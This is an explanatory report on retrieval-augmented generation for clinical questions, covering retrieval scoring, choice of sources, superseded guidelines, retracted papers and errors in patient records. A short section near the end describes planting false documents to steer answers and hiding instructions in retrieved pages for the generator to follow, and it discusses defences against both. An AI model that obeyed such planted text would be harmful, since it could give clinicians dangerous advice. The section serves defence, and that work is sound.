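# Retrieval-augmented generation in clinical settings: retrieval quality, safety and oversight

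## How a clinical retrieval system produces an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from a chosen set of documents. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Without RAG, it answers a medical question from what it learned in training. A RAG system first searches the documents for passages that resemble the question and puts the best matches into the model's prompt, the text it receives as input. The model then writes its answer from those passages, usually with citations.

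Researchers have tried the method across much of medicine. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, 24 of them in psychiatry and neurology, and found that question answering was the most common task. Commercial services such as OpenEvidence, which many US physicians consult, work in a similar way.

### Why medicine adopted it

A model's knowledge ends with its training data, but clinical advice keeps changing. One recent example is the advice on acute ischemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery to the brain. In January 2026, the *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) replaced the advice that the American Heart Association and American Stroke Association had issued in 2018 and updated in 2019. One treatment is thrombolysis, in which an intravenous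 drug dissolves the clot at some risk of bleeding in the brain. According to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), the new guideline endorses either alteplase or tenecteplase in the first 4.5 hours. A model with older training data may still name only alteplase.

With retrieval, a hospital can add the new guideline to its source collection, the set of documents the system may search, without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents this update as a union of two sets, K_updated = K ∪ K_new. This slightly oversimplifies the update, because a union keeps everything in the old collection, including the superseded guideline, which someone must remove.

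Clinicians also need to check what they read. Language models sometimes produce fluent statements with no basis in any source, and a physician can't tell which statements those are from an answer without citations. Citations let her check a recommendation or a dose in a minute instead of searching for the source herself. Yang and colleagues add the more practical reason that, without retrieval, a general-purpose model has no access to a hospital's own guidelines or the patient's data.

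### From question to answer

In a hypothetical case, a woman arrives at an emergency department three hours after one leg went weak, and she cannot walk. She scores only 2 on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), a bedside examination on which higher numbers mean worse deficits. She takes apixaban, one of the blood thinners known as direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs), and last took it yesterday evening. The physician enters these facts into the retrieval system and asks whether she qualifies for thrombolysis.

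Most of the preparation took place long before she typed anything. Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare*, divide the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. Indexing starts by splitting each document into passages, which many developers call chunks and which the system stores and retrieves as units. The stroke guideline is well suited to this because its publishers use a "modular knowledge chunk format": a table of recommendations, a short synopsis, then supporting text for each recommendation. Even so, the part on deciding whom to treat becomes several passages, because it has 14 recommendations and runs over several pages.

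A neural network called an embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the text. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with related meanings. The system stores these lists in a vector database, which can quickly find the closest matches among a very large number of entries.

When the question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too. The retriever, the part of the system that selects passages, can now compare the question with every passage by calculation. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a question q and a passage p,

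cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The dot product q · p multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of q's squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the embeddings' directions. A value of 1 means the two embeddings point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose each embedding had just three numbers and the question's embedding were (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The table shows the calculation for three passages from the guideline. All the vectors are invented.

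| Passage | Invented embedding | Dot product with question | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thrombolysis for mild, non-disabling deficits | (4, 4, 7) | 8 + 4 + 14 = 26 | 9 | 26 / (3 × 9) = 0.96 |
| Fast thrombolysis for disabling deficits | (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 3 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| Treatment of fever after stroke | (2, −2, 1) | 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 | 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44 |

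The system passes on only the k highest-ranked passages (the top-k), and the developer chooses k. With k = 2, the fever passage drops out. The top-ranked passage is the wrong one for this patient. This can easily happen when a question mentions a low stroke score, because the question then resembles text about mild strokes. Cosine similarity measures resemblance, and a passage can closely resemble a question while giving the opposite of the right answer.

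An older way of ranking compares words directly and needs no neural network. The standard formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) derive from a probabilistic model of relevance in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*. BM25 raises a passage's score for each word in the question that the passage contains. Rare words add more. "Apixaban" might occur in only a few passages and add a lot, while "patient" occurs in almost all of them and adds almost nothing. Repeating a word adds less each time, so the tenth mention adds much less than the second. BM25 also lowers the scores of long passages, because they are more likely to contain any given word.

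Keyword search and embedding models fail in different ways. Keyword search can miss synonyms such as "cancer" and "neoplasm", an example from He and colleagues, which an embedding model can match. In the stroke case, a physician who types "blood thinner" may get nothing from BM25 if the passage has only "DOAC". Embeddings, however, can blur clinically important details. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend tenecteplase at 0.25 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to 25 mg, and in the next recommendation advise against 0.4 mg per kilogram. The two recommendations are worded almost identically, so an embedding model may represent them in nearly the same way. BM25 can separate them when the question contains the dose.

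Most systems use embedding search. Of the 224 studies in Yang and colleagues' review that reported a retrieval method, 189 used embeddings alone, 11 used keywords alone and 24 combined the two. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that takes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates.

The last component is the generator, the language model that writes the answer. He et al. summarize the whole chain as y = G(q, S(q, R(q, K))), where the retriever R picks passages from the collection K for the question q, an optional reranker S reorders them, and the generator G produces the answer y. The generator receives a text prompt containing instructions, the labeled passages, and the question. The instructions typically tell the model to rely on the passages and to put a passage's label after each statement that draws on it. The model generates those labels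 the same way it generates every other word, so a correctly formatted citation may still point to a passage that does not support the statement.

For the invented patient, a sound answer would describe her deficit as disabling despite the low score, because she cannot walk. It would state that she is within the 4.5-hour window, state the dose for either drug, and include a reminder to measure blood glucose first. It would then need to address the apixaban.

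### What the system searches

Published guidance alone cannot answer the question because the patient takes apixaban. Guideline Central's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), a pocket edition of the guideline, lists taking a DOAC, such as apixaban, within the previous 48 hours as a relative contraindication to thrombolysis. The safety of thrombolysis in such patients is unknown, and the physician has to weigh benefit against risk case by case. The considerations include the time of the last dose and kidney function, which are in the patient's record. They also include the availability of drugs that reverse the anticoagulant and blood tests that measure its effect, which depends on the hospital.

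Researchers have most often studied the use of these systems to search literature and guidelines. Yang and colleagues counted 90 studies that drew on scientific literature and 68 that drew on clinical guidelines. Amugongo and colleagues describe an early system in which Ge and colleagues embedded guidance documents on liver disease, matched users' questions against them and had a GPT model write the replies. These replies were more specific than those of ordinary ChatGPT. Anyone can inspect documents of this kind, and many hospitals can share the work of checking them.

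A hospital's own protocols contain details that national guidance leaves open. The guideline includes two drug options, but an emergency department may stock only one, and its protocol will also list whom to call and how quickly the laboratory can return a result. Much less research covers retrieval from local protocols. Of the 229 studies whose data source Yang and colleagues could classify, only 36 used private data alone, and another 9 combined private and public data. Those figures include studies that used patient records, so work on local protocols must be rarer still.

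The third use is searching one patient's record for facts about that patient. Thompson and colleagues, in work that Amugongo and colleagues review, retrieved snippets from patients' records and had a language model decide from them who had pulmonary hypertension. The retriever used text patterns written with a physician's help instead of embeddings. The system scored 0.75 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the true cases without raising false alarms, against 0.62 for a decision rule devised by expert physicians. Records bring difficulties that guidelines mostly lack. A medication list may be months out of date, a later note may contradict an earlier one, and a patient may be taking apixaban even if the chart never mentions it. The system must also search only the right patient's chart.

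### Where error can enter

The answer may be missing from the collection even when the right document seems to be there. The stroke guideline's advice on recent DOAC use is in a color-coded table. Extracting text from the PDF posted by Hendrick Health, a Texas hospital system, yields the table's title and color key but none of its rows, presumably because the table is stored as an image. The Nebraska health department's copy has the same gap, and extraction also lost whole pages, including the one with the dosing table. A hospital that loaded either file this way would have the guideline in its collection but not the passage needed for this patient. The remaining text on the subject is a paragraph on research gaps, which describes several observational studies that found no extra bleeding in DOAC patients who received thrombolysis and calls for better studies. An answer based on that paragraph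 alone could easily be more encouraging than the table. It would be safer for the system to abstain and report that its sources do not settle the question.

The retriever can also fail to pass on an answer that is in the collection. In the supporting text, separate from the recommendations, Prabhakaran and colleagues explain that leg weakness can produce an NIHSS score of 2 and still count as disabling if the person cannot walk. With k = 2, as in the worked example, the generator would receive two opposing recommendations without the explanation that helps choose between them. The physician would see a tidy answer with genuine citations, and only the ranked list of passages would reveal the omission. Developers therefore measure retrieval separately from the answers.

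Even when retrieval succeeds, the generator can omit or misstate what the retrieved text says. It might attach the 0.4 mg dose to the recommendation for 0.25 mg, leave out the 25 mg maximum, or add something from its training that contradicts the text. Better search does not prevent these errors, but a reviewer can find them by comparing the answer with the retrieved text line by line.

The hardest error to notice is an accurate report of an outdated statement. The abstract of a stroke registry study by Matusevicius, Säflund and colleagues opens with the rule then in force, that thrombolysis is contraindicated in patients who took a DOAC within 48 hours, although the study examined outcomes in patients who received the treatment anyway. A system that retrieved the opening sentence could quote and cite it correctly and still advise the physician against treatment, whereas the 2026 guideline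 calls for an individual decision. Even a current guideline can miss recent evidence. Prabhakaran and colleagues added studies to the 2026 guideline only up to March 2025, while the review *Acute Ischemic Stroke in 2026* already cites HOPE, a trial published later that year, as evidence that thrombolysis may work up to 24 hours after onset in patients selected by brain imaging.

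## Choosing the sources and keeping them current

A retrieval system can cite only what its source collection contains, so a hospital has to choose the sources before it tunes the system. The hospital can let the system search the open web, an index of medical literature, a closed set of guidelines, or the hospital's own protocols.

| Source | Coverage | Authority | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Widest, including rare conditions and recent news | Mixed: society guidelines sit beside blogs and health portals | New pages appear within days, and old ones stay up |
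| Literature index | Wide, including topics that no guideline addresses | Mostly peer-reviewed, but single studies often disagree | New papers arrive constantly; news of retractions may not |
| Closed set of guidelines | Only topics that an expert panel has taken up | High, because the panel has weighed the studies | Fixed on the day of copying until someone updates it |
| Local protocols | Only the hospital's own practice, such as the drugs it stocks | Staff must follow them, but few outsiders check them | Depends on the hospital's document control |

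Most research has used sources that are easy to obtain. Amugongo and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed mainly used the web, PubMed (the US government's index of biomedical papers) and a large compilation of medical vocabularies. English accounted for 78.9% of the datasets and Chinese for the rest, so there is little published evidence for hospitals that work in other languages.

OpenEvidence is the best-known service built on a literature index. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave it 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations it returned. They found no confirmed fabrications, and most citations were to recent papers in high-impact journals. They did not check whether the papers supported the answers.

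A closed set is easier to inspect, but it goes out of date. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system for querying guidelines from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance for the health service in England. The system's copy of the guidelines dates from July 16, 2025, so a hospital that kept using it would miss every later change. Closed sets also leave out unusual cases. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) presents a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, on clinical problems that guidelines do not cover, and its retrieval system searches published case reports instead. A case report usually describes a single patient, which makes it much weaker evidence than a guideline, but for some diseases little other evidence exists.

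Local protocols and national guidelines sometimes disagree, often because the protocol is older. The hospital should decide in advance which one takes precedence on each subject. In the stroke case, the guideline might determine who qualifies for thrombolysis, and the protocol might determine which of the two drugs the nurse fetches. If the protocol still contains a rule that the guideline has dropped, the physician needs to see both versions, and the protocol's owner needs to know.

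### Limiting a web search to trusted sites

A hospital can get current information from the web and avoid the worst pages by whitelisting, which means letting the search tool retrieve only from approved sites. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, measured the effect of whitelisting using 130 neurology questions drawn from the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN). Half asked for facts and half described a case.

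Three versions of Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, answered every question four times with the whole web available and four times with the search limited to aan.com and neurology.org, which carry the academy's guidelines and journals. The researchers also put each question to OpenEvidence four times, for a total of 3,640 answers. Two physicians with a background in neurology rated each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced it, and a senior neurologist settled their disagreements. The two physicians agreed well (κ = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

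| Perplexity model | Correct, open web | Correct, whitelisted |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

OpenEvidence scored 82%. Its four answers to each question were identical, probably because the service stores and reuses them, so the score is based on 130 distinct answers.

Sonar, the weakest model, gained the most from whitelisting, which cut its share of wrong answers by about a third from 11.7% on the open web. The raters used "wrong" only for answers that missed the question or contained incorrect, very incomplete or potentially harmful information. For the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, and the improvement came from inaccurate answers becoming correct. A buyer using a strong model may therefore find that a whitelist improves precision more than safety.

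Whitelisting also made answers more consistent. The rating changed between repeats for about a third of the questions with open-web Sonar, compared with 13% with whitelisted Sonar-Pro.

Sonar's answers had half the odds of a higher rating when it cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal (odds ratio 0.50), and about twice the odds when it cited at least one source from the AAN or its journals (2.18). Sonar-Pro also did better with AAN citations, but Masanneck and colleagues found no significant association between either kind of source and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's ratings. These are associations, and they could arise partly because easy questions bring up guideline pages more readily.

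The study's design favors restricting the search, because all the questions came from AAN guidelines and the AAN sites contained the answers. A physician on a ward can't be sure that the approved sites will contain the answer. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but note that they had partly paraphrased the questions, that no system came close to a perfect score, and that OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader index. The comparison with OpenEvidence is weak evidence, because its 82% is also about what the strongest Perplexity model scored on the open web, and its makers have not published its technical design. The researchers propose a better test, which would keep the AAN questions but restrict the search to European guidelines. A hospital can run its own version by including questions whose answers lie outside the approved sites.

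A whitelist also does nothing about age. A society's website can carry both its current guideline and the one it replaced.

### Why similarity search cannot see the date

Brain death, the permanent loss of brain function, is legally death in many countries. Physicians establish it with a bedside examination and a breathing test, and they must not begin too early. In an invented example, a hospital's document collection still contains its 2012 protocol alongside the 2024 version. The 2012 protocol tells physicians to wait at least 6 hours after a cardiac arrest before the examination. The 2024 protocol raises the wait to 24 hours in an otherwise identical sentence.

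Suppose the old sentence has the embedding (3, 2, 6) and the new one (2, 3, 6). Each has length 7, and their dot product is 6 + 6 + 36 = 48, so their cosine similarity is 48/49, or 0.98. A physician asks how long to wait after a cardiac arrest before examining for brain death, and her question has the embedding (2, 1, 2), with length 3. Its cosine similarity is 20/21, or 0.95, with the old sentence and 19/21, or 0.90, with the new one.

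The outdated rule ranks first. Rewording the question might reverse the order, but only by luck, because the calculation doesn't account for whether a protocol is in force. BM25 gives the two sentences the same score because they differ only in a number that the question doesn't contain. A reranker analyzes the words more closely, but it can't use a date that isn't in the passage. The date is often missing because it's on the title page, which is separated from the passage when the document is split.

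Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, collected PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025 to answer standard questions about medicines, such as how to take them and what side effects to expect. They ranked the abstracts by a combined score for similarity to the question, variety and recency, and used a classifier to estimate how strongly each abstract contradicted the others found for the same question. The top band for contradiction included 29% of the lowest-ranked abstracts and 26% of the highest-ranked. A high rank was therefore almost no protection against conflicting evidence, although some of the apparent contradictions may only reflect studies of different patients.

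### What an outdated passage does to the answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested whether models disregard outdated passages, using 317 cases in which official advice had reversed, 87 of them in medicine. One example is the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. The researchers first asked each model the question without retrieval. If it answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document in the prompt and counted how often the answer became wrong.

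Without an instruction to trust the document, a Llama model dropped 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the prompt told them to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their training, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Clinical systems typically include such an instruction so that the generator follows new guidelines over its older training, but it also makes an outdated guideline more dangerous.

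Outdated documents also misled larger and newer models. In medicine, under the stronger instruction, Llama-70B lost 91% of its correct answers and Qwen-72B lost 85%. GPT-5.5, which had answered almost everything correctly without retrieval, got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong after being given one outdated document. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they were able to use what they retrieved. The test is harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because the outdated document was a short, unambiguous recommendation with no current one beside it.

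Retrieving old and new sources together does less harm, and the harm is less consistent. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions based on real differences between earlier and later versions of the same guideline. The options included the current recommendation, the outdated one and "I don't know". They then gave two models access to two packages of search tools.

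| Model | No search | With ToolUniverse | With Biomni |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5 | 79.7% | 85.3% | 76.6% |

The table shows how often each model chose the current recommendation. Only one of the four combinations helped much, and two made the results worse. Guan and colleagues examined a failure in which the search had found the right guideline, but a web search had added documents that contradicted it, and the model answered wrongly. They attribute the error to this conflict, which is plausible, but they give only one case and do not measure how often it happens.

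Javadi and colleagues tried to measure the effect of conflict directly. They gave five models either the best-ranked abstracts or the most contradictory ones and compared the answers with official Australian patient leaflets. Word overlap with the leaflets was lower when the abstracts contradicted one another. They report an average fall of 18.2%, but the figures in their results table work out to about 12%. Most of that fall also appeared with the *least* contradictory abstracts, presumably because they were less relevant than the best-ranked ones. Contradiction itself explains only a few percentage points, and word overlap is a crude measure of whether an answer is right.

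### Keeping superseded guidance out

The safest remedy is to stop the old passage from reaching the generator at all. For that, every passage needs a record of when its advice applied, stored with the embedding. For the two brain-death protocols it might look like this:

| Field | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | March 1, 2012 | May 1, 2024 |
| In force until | May 1, 2024 | (blank) |
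| Superseded by | 2024 protocol | (blank) |
| Waiting period | 6 hours | 24 hours |

For a question about care on date t, the system admits a passage only if

start ≤ t < end,

where a blank end date counts as the indefinite future. In December 2026 the old protocol fails this test and the new one passes, whatever their similarity scores.

The filter that removes outdated passages has to run before the search. If the system retrieves only one passage (k = 1) and filters afterwards, the search can return the old rule, which the filter then removes. The generator receives nothing, even though the current rule is in the collection. The same can happen with a larger k if old versions take all k places.

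If a system has to show an old passage, the passage should state the date its advice stopped applying, because an issue date alone is not enough. Ahmed and colleagues tested four models on 50 reversals, showing them the same old document twice and changing only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and superseded the second. With dates alone, the models barely changed their answers. When the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-70B switched in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters improved less.

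Simply favoring newer documents helps less. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a reranker that combined similarity with recency and signs that a document had been replaced. They tested it on sets of one current and two outdated documents. With accurate dates, it lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It did little without dates, and wrong dates could move an outdated document up the ranking. Such errors are easy to make, since a hospital that uploads a 2012 PDF to its intranet in 2025 may well give it a 2025 date.

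Someone also has to notice when a guideline changes. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this for breast and prostate cancer guidelines from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which revises some of its guidance on a rolling schedule. The system scans each new PDF for wording that announces an update and marks the document. When the retrieved passages explicitly record a change, it adds a note to the answer. A separate check flags a claim as outdated only if it can quote a newer passage.

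The researchers' test included questions that mention both an outdated standard of care and the current one. Another language model graded the answers against clinicians' answers, and the table gives the percentage it judged fully correct.

| Generator | No retrieval | Keyword search | Embedding search | SentryLine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.2 | 42.6 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.3 | 62.0 | 53.7 | 50.9 |
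| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.5 | 50.9 | 43.5 | 59.3 |

The results are mixed. The percentages imply 108 questions of this type, so SentryLine's lead over keyword search with Llama was two questions. With DeepSeek-R1, it did worse than both ordinary methods. Gemini did better with no retrieval than with keyword or embedding search, as one would expect if those searches were retrieving superseded advice. SentryLine also searches differently, using a language model to navigate each guideline's outline, so the table can't show how much the date checks contributed. But Kumar and colleagues reported much larger gains on questions that need several steps of reasoning.

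Withdrawing an old version is simpler than filtering it, and usually better for a bedside tool. But a physician reviewing a death from 2019 needs the guidelines that applied then, and language models are bad at recalling them. When Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 what the earlier guideline had recommended, it was right only 38% of the time without search and 52% with the better set of tools. A hospital can keep old versions in a separate archive that the bedside tool cannot search.

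A medical society may revise three recommendations in a guideline and leave forty unchanged, so each recommendation needs its own end date, as well as the document's. After each update, the hospital can rerun a short list of questions whose answers have just changed, such as whether apixaban within 48 hours rules out thrombolysis. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review, recommends similar tests, covering version control and performance after guideline updates, before such systems support live decisions.

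### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers whose findings are no longer reliable, for instance because of error or misconduct. A retracted paper usually stays online, and its text still matches the same questions. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers, including a much-cited 2006 paper on amyloid protein and memory. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

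ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 retracted papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold for research, did so for none. When asked only about the topic, Microsoft Copilot presented the retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases and SciSpace in 8. Labenbacher and colleagues tested OpenEvidence on some of the papers because it covers only health care. It did well on topic overviews but was poor at recognizing a retraction when asked about one.

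Other tests found wide differences between tools. When asked questions based on 21 retracted papers, Ai2 ScholarQA used 17 of them, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, according to an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by beSpacific. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with 93 questions about stem cells. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek one. DeepSeek's low figure may reflect a failure to find the retracted papers rather than caution, since ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind each question.

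The generator cannot reliably identify retracted papers from its training alone. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. The models classified 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. The system needs to look up each paper's retraction status by matching its identifier against PubMed's retraction notices or the records of Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications.

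The system also needs to check for retractions repeatedly. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found that half of 1,330 retracted trials had stood for more than 21 months before retraction, and a quarter for more than seven years. A single check on the day of indexing would miss nearly all of them. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, identifies user-uploaded PDFs as another gap, since a copy saved before the retraction carries no notice.

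Indexing only guidelines doesn't protect a hospital from retracted evidence, because guidelines rest on reviews, and reviews pool trials. Xu and colleagues traced retracted trials into 847 systematic reviews and recalculated 3,902 pooled results without them. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the results and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Evidence from 68 reviews whose conclusions depended heavily on retracted trials had gone into 157 guideline documents. That doesn't prove the recommendations wrong, since a panel usually has other evidence. But *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Checking the guideline's own status won't reveal retracted trials in the evidence behind it, so for high-risk recommendations the hospital should also check the studies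 in the reference list.

### False and planted text

Outdated guidance and retracted papers get into a collection without anyone intending harm, but someone can also plant false text to change the answers to particular questions, or hide instructions in a page for the generator to follow. Ahmed and colleagues mention *PoisonedRAG* (2025), in which Zou and colleagues showed that a few planted texts can steer the answer to a chosen question even in a very large collection. The results on outdated documents help explain why, since models dropped correct answers after seeing a single plausible document that nobody had written to deceive them. A forgery would therefore not need to be especially clever.

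The strongest defense against planted documents is control over who can add them. In a closed collection, the system logs each file's origin and a named person approves it, so an outsider has to get the file past that person. Limiting a web search to approved sites removes most anonymous pages, but it still allows everything on those sites, including anything an intruder has put there.

Developers can also have the system treat retrieved text only as material to read, not as instructions, and check high-risk advice such as doses against a second, independent source. They can limit what the system can do. A tool that only displays text can mislead a physician, but it can't place an order or send a record to a stranger. None of these measures is complete, so the collection also needs a way to remove a suspect document at once and find every answer that used it.

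### Errors in the patient's record

A patient's record has the same weaknesses and fewer safeguards. Many people write in it, often in a hurry, and nobody issues a corrected edition. It can also contain text from outside the hospital, such as letters from other clinics and messages from the patient.

Suppose the woman with the weak leg started apixaban in June. A note from March correctly states that she takes no blood thinners, and clinicians have since copied that sentence into four later notes. A search for passages about blood thinners with k = 5 may return the March note and its four copies, and leave out the cardiologist's letter that records the prescription. These would appear in the generator's input as five notes in agreement, the last of them recent, and the physician would read that her patient takes no anticoagulant while deciding whether to give thrombolysis.

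The system can reduce this risk by merging identical sentences and showing when each first appeared. To find current drugs, it should search prescriptions and pharmacy records first, because they change when the treatment changes, and use the narrative notes only as a supplement. These records can still be incomplete or out of date, so the answer should show each entry's date and origin and prompt the physician to ask the patient or her family when she took the last dose.

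Facts in a patient's record go out of date at different rates. A diagnosis of epilepsy from 2009 may still hold, but a kidney function result from last month may be useless for judging how much apixaban remains in the blood today. A single age cutoff for the whole record would either exclude the diagnosis or keep the outdated result. Developers need separate age limits for drugs, laboratory results, diagnoses and allergies, and clinicians should set them.

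The system must restrict each search to one patient's identifier before it compares any embeddings. Two people admitted with the same kind of stroke can have almost identical notes, so similarity search will readily mix them if both records are in one index. The database should enforce this restriction, because a generator can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. A tester can check the restriction with two fictitious patients who share a name and a diagnosis but take different drugs.

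Even when a filter always selects the right patient's chart, that chart can contain facts about other people. A clerk may have scanned another patient's letter into it, or the family history may record that the patient's mother took warfarin. If splitting the record into passages cuts off the heading "Family history", the passage looks like a statement about the patient. Keeping the heading, date and patient's identifier attached to every passage lets the physician catch some of these mistakes when she opens the source.

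## Choosing the embedding model

A guideline in the source collection helps only if the retriever can find it. With embedding search, that depends on the model that turns the text into numbers. Hospitals can choose among dozens of embedding models, many of them free to download. Some have "clinical" or "Bio" in their names, but the name is weak evidence of how well a model searches. Whether the developers trained it to match questions with passages matters more.

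### Training on matched pairs

Developers train a retrieval model using a method called contrastive training. They feed the model batches of pairs, each made up of a question and a passage that answers it. For each question, its own passage counts as the right answer and every other passage in the batch counts as a wrong one. Training adjusts the model so that each question's embedding moves closer to the embedding of its own passage and further from those of the other passages.

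The usual objective is the InfoNCE loss, a number that training makes as small as it can. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MedHEB*, use it to train a medical embedding model. In slightly simplified notation, the loss for a batch of B pairs is

L = −(1/B) × Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(qᵢ, pᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(qᵢ, pⱼ) / τ) ]

Here qᵢ is the embedding of question i, pᵢ is the embedding of its own passage, and pⱼ runs over the embeddings of all the passages in the batch. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how much the loss depends on the other passages closest to the question. When a question is much more similar to its own passage than to the others, the fraction is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the question adds almost nothing to the loss.

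In a batch of three pairs with τ = 0.1, suppose one question has a cosine of 0.8 with its own passage and 0.6 and 0.5 with the other two. The three exponentials are e⁸ = 2,981, e⁶ = 403 and e⁵ = 148, so the fraction is 2,981/3,532 = 0.84 and the question's loss is 0.17. If the second passage had a cosine of 0.78, the fraction would fall to 0.54 and the loss would rise to 0.63. Training therefore pushes hardest against the wrong passages most similar to the question. Li and colleagues set τ to 0.01, which strengthens this effect.

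An embedding model trained this way learns to distinguish between passages that appear in the same batch. If the passage recommending tenecteplase at 0.25 mg per kilogram never shares a batch with the one advising against 0.4 mg per kilogram, nothing in the training pushes their embeddings apart.

Some answers treated as wrong during training are right. For example, two patients' normal chest X-rays are clinically equivalent, and training that pushes them apart penalizes a correct match. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring any candidate labeled wrong that scores above the labeled answer by more than a set margin. Test sets can have the same flaw. According to *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026), two widely used Chinese test sets take their questions and answers from medical websites and don't count suitable answers posted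 under other questions. People ask many similar questions about common diseases, so a good model can lose points for finding a correct answer that nobody labeled.

BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, two well-known medical models, were instead trained to guess hidden words in biomedical papers or clinical notes. A model that can fill the gap in "the patient received intravenous ___ for acute stroke" has learned a lot about medical language, but its training never involved comparing a question with a passage. Developers can still get an embedding from such a model, usually by averaging its output over all the words, but the training did nothing to make the cosines between those embeddings meaningful.

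Mikkelsen (2026), in *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, compared models that share an architecture but differ in training. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right document always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. BERT-base, which was trained only to guess missing words, scored 0.25, while BGE-base, which has the same architecture plus retrieval training, scored 0.87. Among biomedical models, BioBERT scored 0.40 and the contrastively trained BioLORD-2023 scored 0.80, although their architectures also differ. Each collection had only 100 documents, and the paired models differ in more than their training objective, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the cause. The gaps are very large, though, and *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025) reports a similar pattern. On a ranking score from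 0 to 1, clinical models without contrastive training reached about 0.13 to 0.17, while a medical model with it reached 0.45.

### When all embeddings point the same way

Models without retrieval training often produce embeddings that point in nearly the same direction for every text, which is called anisotropy. Mikkelsen measures it as the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of randomly chosen pairs of documents.

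An invented example shows the harm. Suppose two numbers represent what a text is about, and the question's embedding is (1, 0). If the model adds a third number, 7, to every embedding regardless of the text's content, the question's embedding becomes (1, 0, 7).

| Passage | Two useful numbers | Cosine with question | With the shared 7 | Cosine with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | (0.8, 0.6, 7) | 49.8/50 = 0.996 |
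| Related but wrong | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | (0.6, 0.8, 7) | 49.6/50 = 0.992 |
| Unrelated | (0, 1) | 0.00 | (0, 1, 7) | 49/50 = 0.980 |

The order is still correct, but the right passage's lead has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.004, so a trivial difference can now reverse it. If an unusual layout makes the right passage's third number 4 instead of 7, its cosine drops to 0.988 and the wrong passage ranks above it, even though the two useful numbers haven't changed.

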